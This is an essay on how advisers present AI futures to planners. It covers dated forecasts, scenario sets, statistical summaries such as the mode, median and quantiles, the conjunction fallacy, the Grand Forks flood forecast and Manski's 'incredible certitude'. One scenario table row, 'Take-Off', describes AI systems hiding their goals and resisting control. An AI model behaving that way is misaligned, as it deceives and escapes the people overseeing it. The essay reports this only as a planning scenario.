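# Asking for the Single Most Likely AI Future: How It Distorts Planning, and When Listing Trajectories Works Better Than Ranking Them

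## AI trajectories, forecasts and scenarios: what planners are given

Governments and companies have to make long-term commitments about artificial intelligence before anyone knows how fast it will advance. A labour ministry sets a five-year retraining budget, an electricity regulator rules on power lines for data centres that will not open until 2030, and a parliament passes a law whose definitions will have to fit models that have not been built yet. The people making these decisions commonly ask their advisers which AI future to plan for.

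Advisers can name a date or an event, or they can give planners a set of possible futures without choosing among them. An *AI trajectory* is a path that AI capability and its effects could take over a stated period, such as "progress slows until 2030". A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as "there is a 40% chance that AI can do most remote office work before 2030". A *probability distribution* gives a probability for each possible outcome. For the same question, it might be 15% before 2028, 25% in 2028 or 2029, 35% in the 2030s, and 25% later or never. A *scenario* is a detailed description of one possible future, such as a 2030 in which AI has replaced most call-centre workers and the benefits office cannot keep up with claims. Planners use scenarios to test a plan, not to predict what will happen.

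*Listing* means setting out several trajectories without saying which is more likely, as when an adviser tells a minister only that AI progress could slow, continue or speed up. *Ranking* means ordering them by likelihood, with or without numbers; the same adviser might call "continue" the most likely and "slow" the least likely. *Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. A panel is in this position if its members' estimates of how many jobs AI will displace by 2030 differ tenfold and they share no method for deciding whose is closer.

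### Dated forecasts

Dated forecasts often extend a measured trend. One popular trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the longest software tasks a model can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives METR's figures as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier data and gives a slower pace of one doubling every seven months.

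Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will manage a task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, that takes just under four more doublings. AI would reach that point around the start of 2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The dates are more than a year apart because they extend trends from different periods of the same benchmark's data. Both dates are for software tasks at a 50% success rate, and the Government Office for Science warns that this does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

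Forecasts for AI research itself work in the same way. In November 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures on how much of the company's research its AI model, Claude, carries out. He concluded that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the forecast with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Mowshowitz also noted that the extrapolation could fail if the laboratories stopped, the estimates were wrong, or research ran into bottlenecks. A busy minister is likely to remember only the date.

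### Sets of futures

In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues instead describe four broad classes of AI progress up to 2030, based on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends.

If progress stalls, current methods hit fundamental limits after 2025, nobody finds a replacement, and AI in 2030 is roughly what it was in late 2025. It is quick at tasks that take a person hours, but it is unreliable and depends on people for detailed instructions and checking. If progress slows, small gains make systems useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days, while people still set the tasks and review the important decisions. If progress continues at its recent rapid pace, systems can do many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month. They work fairly independently within limits that people set, but they still learn poorly on the job and cope badly with messy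 real-world settings. If progress accelerates, systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and can pursue broad strategic goals, revising them as circumstances change. Robots also improve but still trail people in most roles.

Each class has two variants. In those of "continues", for instance, the AI either forgets or is confined to digital work, while "accelerates" can go as far as superintelligence. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. The paper concludes that the evidence could not rule out any of the four classes, which leaves governments with a range from a plateau to systems that broadly exceed human ability.

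The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published its set of AI trajectories and scenarios in June 2026. The set has three trajectories for the pace of progress (slowed, continued, taken off) and five scenarios spread across them. The scenarios vary on six uncertainties: the pace of progress, who controls the best models and who can use them, how secure AI systems are, how widely people adopt them, how many workers they displace, and how far states cooperate.

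| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs and growth | Security and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 for want of computing power, specialised data and better model designs | Job losses stay mostly in junior and routine roles; little extra growth | Defences generally keep pace with attackers |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028, when conflict disrupts supply chains | Considerable job losses; modest growth | Openly available models nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
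| Augmented Growth | Continues; by 2030 AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks | An economic boom with many new jobs; people stay involved in most tasks | Allies agree on safety standards and limit severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | Continues; AI reaches the same level from 2029 | A large share of cognitive workers lose their jobs; profits go mostly abroad | Systems are generally safe |
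| Take-Off | Takes off; from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth with widespread job losses | Developers neglect safety in a race, and AI systems hide their goals and resist control |

The middle two rows are the most useful to the labour ministry. AI can do about the same things in both, but firms adopt it differently, so one ends in a boom with new jobs and the other in mass displacement. Even with an accurate forecast of capability, the ministry would not know which of the two to budget for.

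Both bodies decline to give likelihoods, a choice that other planning specialists dispute. Hobbs and colleagues write that they assign no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain. The Government Office for Science places such estimates "outside the scope" of its work, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Its five scenarios would in any case be hard to rank as written, because probabilities that add up to 100% need mutually exclusive outcomes. The scenarios overlap, and the real future may combine elements of several or move from one to another. The three trajectories come closer to being mutually exclusive.

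Scenario sets still contain judgements of likelihood. The Government Office for Science expects AI systems in 2030 to "likely operate even more autonomously" than today's. Even the lowest point on its capability scale describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so none of its five scenarios includes a stall in AI progress. Leaving a future off the list ranks it below every future on the list, and a planner who receives only the five scenarios may not notice the omission.

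### Why the evidence does not point to one trajectory

Some of the spread comes from how developers have made progress so far. Since 2010 they have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train leading models each year, and the models have improved with some regularity as they grew, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these laws summarise past data and do not guarantee future gains. Estimates they cite suggest that training could keep growing until about 2030, to 10,000 times the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4, before electricity supply begins to limit it. But no one has attempted a training run of that size, and investors will pay for it only if the returns keep coming. A newer method rewards models for reasoning their way to answers that a computer can check. It works best where checking is easy, as in mathematics, and when the OECD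 team stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, nobody knew how far the gains would carry over to other work.

The hardest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own development. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If this help speeds up research a great deal, each model brings the next one sooner, and "accelerates" becomes the natural expectation. If the help is slight, the pace depends mainly on money, chips and human ideas. Early trials of coding assistants had mixed results. Among those that Hobbs and colleagues review, one at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that developers completed tasks at a 26% higher rate with an assistant. In another, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. These trials tested tools from 2025 and earlier,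 which much stronger systems have since replaced.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), an Engadget article titled *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts the verb in quotation marks. The word does need some care, because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and Claude did the work under human supervision. Even so, so large a rise in six months is hard to explain by the rating method alone.

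Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published with a new model in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The qualifier "end-to-end" matters because a laboratory can hand over most of its programming to AI and see only a modest change in its overall pace. If writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI cuts this to nothing, the other 70% remains, so research runs only about 1.4 times as fast.

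On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article also put AI's share of the laboratory's production code at over 75%, but said that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Kavukcuoglu's remark does not refute the October finding, because he was explaining a faster release schedule, not measuring the pace of research as a whole. The October assessment is more careful evidence, but it predates several model releases.

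Google DeepMind's result does not refute Anthropic's, because Anthropic estimated who leads the work, while Google DeepMind asked whether the whole process had become faster, and the two companies use different models. The nearest thing to an outside check covers only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

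This is strong evidence that the loop has begun to matter in at least one laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how much it matters. A year at 1.3 times the old rate brings about 16 months of progress at the old rate, while a year at 3 times brings three years of it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even those who saw that material could plausibly read much of it in several ways. Outsiders who look only at public models can still make a case for a steady trend with one jump in it, as Mowshowitz notes, but the acceleration is clear once the unreleased models are included. So an adviser in a ministry and a researcher inside a laboratory can reason equally well and arrive at different trajectories. Better tests may not resolve this difference soon, because the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure,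 as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of 20 November.

The evidence narrows the range of plausible trajectories. AI systems kept improving through 2026, so the OECD scenario in which AI in 2030 is the same as in late 2025 is already out of date, and any stall would now start from a higher level. The case for "Accelerates" is much stronger than it was in October 2025. But results from a single laboratory can't show whether its speed-up will spread to others or last until 2030. Both British slow scenarios place the slowdown after 2028, so no observation from 2026 could rule them out.

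A labour minister setting the retraining budget can therefore use a single forecast date, which may be wrong by years, or a list of five unranked scenarios. The date is easy to act on, but a budget built on it may fail badly if AI progress takes another path. The list covers other paths but doesn't help the minister decide how much money to allocate to each.

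## What "most likely" means when the outcome is a date or a story

If a minister asks when AI will be able to do most office work and an adviser answers "2028", the adviser may mean the most probable year (the mode), the year by which arrival becomes more likely than not (the median), or the average of all possible years, weighted by probability (the mean). The three coincide if the probabilities form a symmetrical bell shape, but in AI forecasts they rarely do. An event that has not happened yet can't move into the past, but it can be delayed by decades, so the probabilities cluster in the early years and trail off slowly in the later ones. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed, and its mode, median and mean can be years apart.

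### Four ways to pick one number

Quantities show the difference more simply than dates. Suppose a region has 100,000 call-centre jobs, and an adviser forecasts a 35% chance that AI will displace none of them by 2030, a 25% chance that it will displace 10,000, a 25% chance of 30,000 and a 15% chance of 80,000. The same forecast gives four different answers.

| Summary | Definition | What it minimises | Jobs displaced |
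|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most probable outcome | The chance of missing at all | 0 |
| Median | The point with half the probability on each side | The average size of the miss | 10,000 |
| Mean | The average of all outcomes, weighted by probability | The average squared miss | 22,000 |
| 90th percentile, one of the *quantiles* | The point with 90% of the probability at or below it | The average cost, if each job too few costs nine times as much as each job too many | 80,000 |

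The third column comes from *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), which matches common summaries to the penalties, or loss functions, under which each is the best answer. If every miss carries the same penalty, only an exact hit helps, so the adviser should name the most likely outcome. If the penalty grows in proportion to the miss, the median is best. Raising the guess by one job brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it, so raising it reduces the expected penalty until the probabilities on the two sides balance. If the penalty grows with the square of the miss, the mean is best. An error of 50,000 jobs then counts 25 times as much as an error of 10,000, so the small chance of 80,000 pulls the answer up to 22,000, even though the adviser gives that exact figure no chance of occurring.

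People who ask for a "best estimate" seldom say which penalty for error they have in mind. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that forecasters have to supply a prediction "without definition of the word 'best.'" Some forecasters give their mean, some their median or mode, and some move the number up or down because they worry more about missing in one direction than the other.

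Gneiting ran a simulation to show that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster scores best. Three simulated forecasters predicted a volatile daily asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and gave the true mean every day, the "optimist" always said 5, and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting measured each error as a share of the forecast. The statistician lost on those two measures because the mean is not the best forecast under either. Gneiting recommends either announcing the error measure beforehand or asking for a specific summary, such as the median.

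The mode has a further difficulty when the outcome is a date. Time is continuous, so the chance of arrival at any exact instant is zero, and "most likely" means nothing until someone chooses a margin within which a forecast counts as correct. Gneiting shows that the best answer is then the midpoint of the interval of that width with the most probability, so a wider margin can produce a different answer. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) cites a 2014 proof by Heinrich that, for continuous outcomes in general, no scoring rule makes the mode the best forecast. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that indirect methods fail too. Scoring each forecast as either right or wrong does work for countable outcomes such as calendar years, so "Which year is most likely?" is a proper question, but its answer depends on using years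 as the unit.

### A forecast that peaks in 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes unusually complete forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published revised views in April 2026, so the earlier figures are used here to illustrate the arithmetic, not as a current forecast.

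The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the probability by US presidential term and found 28% for the current term (which ends in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms.

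The most likely year is therefore not in the most likely term. The year 2028 is more likely than any other single year, but its probability is at most about 18%, because the whole current term has only 28% and at least 10% falls before 2028. The next term is more likely overall because it has four fairly likely years, though none is as likely as 2028. If a planner only needs to distinguish this term, the next term and anything later, then "anything later" is the most likely, at 37%. So three advisers could tell a minister that the most likely time is 2028, the next presidential term, or after January 2033, and all three would be reporting Kokotajlo's views correctly.

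The median doesn't change in this way, but it hides the spread. Ord notes that in 2026 a median of 2030 becomes "4 years" in conversation, which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years. Kokotajlo in fact gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away. Ord's own distribution, for AI that transforms the world, is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He points out that on this distribution the world could change within a few years, but 10 to 20 years is more likely. People who appear to disagree about AI dates may be describing different parts of similar distributions.

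The mean is the least stable of the summaries because it depends on the far end of the tail. If the last 10% of the probability moved from an average date of 2060 to an average of 2160, the mean would move ten years later while the mode and the median stayed the same. Answers from groups of experts can show the same pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey that asked when respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and let them choose any year from 2012 to 5000. In one group, the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092. For a 90% chance, the median was 2080 and the mean was 2247. A few very late answers can raise the mean this much, and no answer can be early enough to offset them.

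A single date from a model may also have a wide range of possible dates behind it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works through a model in which AI progress speeds itself up. With a current doubling time of 4.5 months, smooth progress leads to an explosion after 16.65 months. This date holds only if progress consists of many small ideas. If it comes in a few large ones, the model gives a wide, right-skewed distribution, with a 14–20% chance of the explosion within a year. The paper uses these numbers to illustrate theorems, not as forecasts. It concludes that a plan based on such a model should follow the current doubling time rather than a calendar date.

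Comparing one forecaster's mode with another's median, or with the same forecaster's later median, adds a gap that doesn't come from disagreement or a change of mind. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers did this with its work. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this level of AI was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. His forecast did move later, but measuring the change from the old modal year of 2027 makes it look about a year larger.

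### The date to be ready by

None of these summaries necessarily gives the date a planner should work towards. Suppose the labour ministry wants a retraining system in place before AI reaches Kokotajlo's threshold. If the system is ready too early, the ministry pays for idle staff and courses that few people need. If it is ready too late, displaced workers go without help. Suppose also that each year late is nine times as bad as each year early.

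If AI has not arrived by the readiness date, postponing that date by a month saves the ministry a month of idle costs. If AI has already arrived, postponing adds a month of lateness, which costs nine times as much. Postponing therefore lowers the expected cost only while the chance that AI has already arrived is below one in ten, so the best date is the 10th percentile of the distribution, which is 2027. This is one year before the mode and three years before the median, and the ministry should choose it even though it thinks arrival by then is unlikely.

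The best readiness date is the quantile of the forecast equal to the yearly cost of being early divided by the sum of the yearly costs of being early and being late. If the two costs are equal, that is the median. The modal year, 2028, happens to be right for a ministry for which being late costs about 2.7 times as much as being early, because 27% of the probability falls by then. If being early costs three times as much as being late, perhaps because the ministry would be training people out of jobs that still need them, the best date is the 75th percentile. That is around 2036, since 76% of the probability falls before January 2037. The same forecast therefore supports readiness dates years apart for planners with different costs.

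The calculation assumes that losses rise steadily with each year, and many do not. A benefits office that collapses in its first month of mass claims suffers most of the damage in that month. The ministry must also be able to meet the date. If the retraining system takes three years to build, a readiness date of 2027 means starting now and accepting that help may come late.

### The probability of a story

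A date is one number, whereas a story about AI links many events, and each added event can lower the story's probability but never raise it. Suppose an adviser tells the ministry that developers will keep adding computing power, AI will come to write most software, this will speed up AI research, firms will quickly adopt the results, call centres will cut most of their staff, and the benefits office will be overwhelmed by claims. If each step has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7^6, or about 12%.

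This may still be the most likely story. With two possibilities at each of six steps there are 64 stories, and if every step splits 70 to 30, the next most likely stories each have a chance of about 5%. The adviser can truthfully call the 12% story the most likely, but a minister who plans only for it will probably be planning for something that doesn't happen. The British government scenarios combine six uncertainties in a similar way, so even a correct ranking of the five scenarios would leave out most of the possible combinations.

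Writers often build a story by asking at each point what is most likely to happen next. This method can miss the most likely story. For example, a company trying to predict how governments will treat AI models over the next two years might see a 40% chance of a strict new law, a 35% chance of a voluntary code whose text the industry has already agreed on, and a 25% chance of no change. The strict law could take any of four equally likely forms. A writer who picks the strict law because it has the highest probability, and then picks one of its forms, ends up with a future that has a 10% chance. The voluntary code, rejected at the first step, is three and a half times as likely as that future, and no change is two and a half times as likely.

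The writer's first choice was reasonable, since a strict law of some kind is the most likely outcome. Whether it counts as one future or four depends on the decision. If the company's lawyers would make the same preparations for all four forms, they should group them and prepare for a strict law. If each form requires a different product, they should treat the four separately, which makes the voluntary code the most likely outcome. The same problem arises with years and presidential terms, though stories lack the standard units that calendars provide.

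The most likely lengths of a forecast's stages don't always add up to the most likely total. Suppose a forecast has five stages, each lasting one year on average, and a stage that is still going is equally likely to end in the next month, however long it has already lasted. Statisticians call this an exponential duration. Its most likely length is zero, because longer durations are steadily less likely. Adding up the five most likely lengths therefore gives zero years, but the most likely total is four years and the average is five.

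Adding up medians is safer but still goes wrong. The median of each stage is about 0.69 years, so five of them make about 3.5 years, but the chance of finishing all five stages by then is only about 27%. A stage can run early by at most its own length but late by any amount, so over several stages the delays outweigh the savings. Only the means add up correctly. A similar problem arises in computer models of AI progress. The AI Futures Project separately reports the date its model gives when every input is at its median, because this sometimes differs significantly from the median date across many simulated runs.

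People reading a story don't do this multiplication, and a well-chosen detail can even raise their estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, which can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The effect was smaller for a pair of questions about oil, with mean estimates of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

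Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause changes the question people answer. A diplomatic break seems quite likely given an invasion, and this impression raises people's estimate that both will happen. The effect matters for AI planning because adding causes is part of writing a scenario. The claim "AI displaces half of the region's call-centre staff by 2030" gives no cause. Adding a price war between model providers and a bank that announces the first big cut makes the story easier to believe but less probable.

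Some critics doubt how deep the error goes, since people who see "suspension" beside "invasion and suspension" may read the first as "suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one version. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a stronger objection, which is that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses this objection with some sympathy, and Tversky and Kahneman also describe ways of asking that reduce the error. If Gigerenzer is right, planners have an easy remedy. An adviser can ask colleagues in how many of 100 imagined futures call centres lose half their staff, and in how many of those the loss follows a price war. The second number then can't exceed the first. But this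 works only if someone breaks the story into parts, which a minister reading a finished scenario usually won't do.

Tversky and Kahneman consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Besides the effect of detail, they note a bias towards plans that succeed through a chain of likely steps. Success makes one clear story, while failure can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways, and people tend to judge success more probable even when the two are equally probable. A five-year AI strategy has the same structure, with one account of how it works and dozens of small ways it could go wrong.

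### The 49-foot forecast

In 1997 Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned for the Red River to peak at 49 feet in the spring flood. The US National Weather Service had forecast that peak on 27 February for a normal amount of further rain and snow, and 47.5 feet if no more fell. According to FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), the city's earthen levees could protect it up to 52 feet, the forecast 49 feet plus a 3-foot safety margin. The river reached 54.35 feet. The levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet, 90% of the city's 52,500 residents evacuated, and the flood damaged 83% of the homes. The National Weather Service put the damage in and around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river, at $3.6 billion.

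The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the agency's review of the flood, found that the river had reached or exceeded the higher of the two figures given in six of 12 earlier outlooks for East Grand Forks. Hardly anyone treated 49 feet as a median. Roger Pielke, who wrote about the flood in *Who decides?* (1999), analysed interviews with local decision-makers from that May, which Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes. Some took 47.5 and 49 feet as the two ends of a range. Some took 49 feet as a maximum, as the local newspaper did, and others as an exact prediction. Those who saw it as uncertain gave margins of one to six feet.

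Past errors suggested an uncertainty of about 10%, or 4.9 feet. If this was a typical error (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the chance that the river would rise above 52 feet was about 27%. If it was closer to a worst case (two standard deviations), the chance was about 11%. Neither figure appeared in the outlook. If each missing foot of levee costs a city far more than each extra foot, the city should build to a high percentile, for the same reason that the labour ministry should be ready at a low one.

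Repeating the number made it look more certain than it was. The National Weather Service's day-by-day record lists 49 feet in every outlook from 27 February to 13 April. On 3 April the agency's model output suggested a peak well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard then brought one to three inches of precipitation, and the agency kept the figure but dropped the words "with normal" precipitation, which were no longer true. The number was only 0.2 feet above the record of 1979, a flood the city had survived, so residents found it reassuring. From 14 April forecasters raised the predicted crest in small steps, from 50 feet to 54 feet within about four days. Crews kept adding another foot to the levees until it was too late to move their resources to places they could have saved.

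The outlook also left out the dangerous case, a spring with more precipitation than normal. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, the agency calculated peaks only for zero and for normal precipitation. The agency concluded in its review that the river would generally not have exceeded the outlook values without the blizzard. A third figure, for a wet spring, would have prompted the city to ask how high the water could go.

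But better probabilities might not have been enough. The flood was higher than any on record, and the curve that forecasters used to convert the river's flow into a height became inaccurate at such levels. Ice, bridges and the river's very gentle slope held the water higher than the curve predicted. Varying the rainfall but keeping the same curve would have produced too narrow a range of likely heights. The single number also helped the US Army Corps of Engineers, which used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood defences. The forecasters' earlier warning had only called the flood risk "severe" and gave the Corps no figure to work with.

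The agency's review recommended that it publish the chance of the river exceeding various heights. In March 2009, MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, upstream. Readers could at least tell that this was a median, though the height still surprised the city administrator. Forecasts of advanced AI have no equivalent of the 12 earlier outlooks, because the event has never happened and nobody can count how often past medians proved too early. The 1997 reviewers also asked people along the river what they wanted from a forecast. Some wanted a full set of probabilities and some a single "best" estimate, and some of those who asked for a range said they would use only its highest value.

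## Why decision-makers ask for one answer, and the case for giving it

Advisers to governments often assume that ministers want one number, though some of the people along the Red River wanted a full set of probabilities. Much of the evidence that ministers want one number comes from the advisers themselves.

### What officials have asked for

Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee about an old rule he gave his intelligence officers (*Intelligence Reform*, 2004). He wanted to know what they knew and what they didn't know, and then, on that basis, he asked them to "tell me what you think is most likely to happen".

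Powell complained that he received too many worst cases. He told the committee that worst-case analysis suits military planners, but diplomats usually face something far short of the worst and have to decide how much goodwill to use on it. He also wanted to know what would influence events and what it would take to change them, which no one can learn from a single prediction.

The written version of Powell's remarks contains only the rule. Speaking to the committee, he added that he held his officers accountable for what they called a fact and for what they ruled out, but not for the "most likely" judgement, because deciding whether to act on it was his job. Powell heard one answer, but only after his officers had told him how much they didn't know, so a minister who asks only what is most likely learns much less.

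President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Charles Manski (2018) repeats this as a circulating story in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, without naming the economist or the occasion. Nobody seems to have published a first-hand account, so the story is better evidence of what economists believe about politicians than of what Johnson wanted.

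Two people told Manski similar things about what they expected clients to want. At a 1988 conference where he presented early work that gave ranges instead of single estimates, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In 2010 Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions.

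Intelligence analysts report the same pressure. Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, writes that many requests from policymakers amount to "tell me what is going to happen". He borrows a comparison from Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, in which analysts are best at scouting reports on the opposing team, while policymakers expect to hear the final score. But policymakers who are asked directly what they want give answers ranging from "just the facts" to something like clairvoyance. The demand for one answer is therefore common but not universal, and advisers may sometimes give a single answer when nobody has asked for one.

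### Incredible certitude

Manski uses *incredible certitude* for exact predictions that rest on weak data and assumptions their authors can't defend. He lists six practices that contribute to it. The AI examples below are illustrative.

| Practice | Meaning | What it might look like in AI planning |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | Every department uses the same arrival date because the first report did |
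| Dueling certitudes | Experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions | One consultancy predicts 80,000 lost jobs and another predicts none, and neither gives a range |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Researchers choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want | A software vendor assumes that every firm will adopt its product quickly |
| Wishful extrapolation | Researchers extend a finding using assumptions that don't hold | An adviser applies a trend in software tasks to nursing |
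| Illogical certitude | Researchers draw a conclusion from an error of logic | An adviser decides that AI destroys no jobs because one small study failed to detect any losses |
| Media overreach | Journalists report a finding too early or exaggerate it | A newspaper prints a forecaster's most likely year as the expected date |

Manski's main example of conventional certitude is the CBO's *score*, a single figure for a bill's effect on the federal budget. In March 2017 the CBO and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that a bill to repeal part of President Obama's health-care law would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They acknowledged that it was hard to predict how states, insurers, employers and patients would respond, and wrote that they had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but didn't say how widely those outcomes were spread. The economist Alan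 Auerbach had written in 1996 that, for similar estimates of tax changes, analysts could often honestly report a number half or twice as large. If that held for the health bill, the saving could have been anywhere from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. He also worries that both parties, which currently take the office's scores at face value, could abruptly stop trusting them if an aggrieved politician showed how fragile the numbers are.

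Researchers can also avoid uncertainty by answering a different question from the one they were asked. Manski calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude, and often finds it in medical research. AI forecasters do the same when a minister asks about office work and they answer with a date based on METR's trend in software tasks.

Careful research doesn't prevent false certainty in public debate. In 2018 Manski praised climate scientists for carefully quantifying uncertainty. Yet *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds every form of incredible certitude in the American debate over climate change, both among those who cite an overwhelming consensus and in a 2025 Department of Energy report that firmly rejects policies based on mainstream research.

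Manski attributes the habit to incentives. Other researchers reward strong and novel findings, and the public, impatient for solutions, rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. He doubts the usual excuse that people can't cope with uncertainty, partly because only about 3–7% of people ever suffer from generalised anxiety disorder, the condition psychologists most associate with intolerance of uncertainty. This is a weak argument, since a minister without the disorder can still be impatient with ranges. It is more useful to look at how ministers respond when they are given probabilities.

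### A report for Israel's foreign minister

In early 1975 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was travelling between Egypt and Israel to negotiate an agreement. He passed on the CIA's judgement that the region would face dire consequences if the talks failed, and Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed. But confidence in Israeli intelligence was low after the surprise of the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died in three weeks. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Alon, doubted the pessimistic view and wanted his own analysis.

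Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe how they produced it. Zvi Lanir led a new research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was the psychologist who later ran the Istanbul study with Tversky. Kahneman admired decision analysis, in which a decision-maker puts a value on every outcome and weights it by its probability. He and Lanir thought it unrealistic to ask political leaders for such values, so they kept only the probabilities. Their model was an aircraft cockpit with one dial for each event that might seriously worry a national leader. The leader would only need to notice when a dial moved or showed something unexpected, without studying the exact readings.

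Lanir and Alon settled on five outcomes for the negotiations:

- The talks succeed.
- The talks fail, in the American view, because Egypt makes unreasonable demands on matters between the two countries.
- The talks fail, in the American view, because Egypt makes unreasonable demands on matters involving other Arab states.
- The talks fail, in the American view, because Israel is too rigid.
- The United States abandons the talks early and blames neither side.

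The research team then chose 22 critical events, including all-out war with Syria, the loss of Iranian oil supplies and a change of regime in Jordan. Each had to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event happened.

The nineteen interviewees were intelligence analysts at the ministry, academic experts, and mid-level ministry staff who worked on other matters. Graduate students trained by Kahneman interviewed each of them for about three hours, all within two working days. The interviewees estimated how likely each event was to happen before the end of 1975, both if the talks succeeded and if they failed. If the reason for failure changed the probability by more than ten points, they gave separate figures for each reason. To settle on a number, they compared betting on the event with betting on a wheel of fortune. They also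 ranked seven possible first consequences of each kind of failure and explained their answers.

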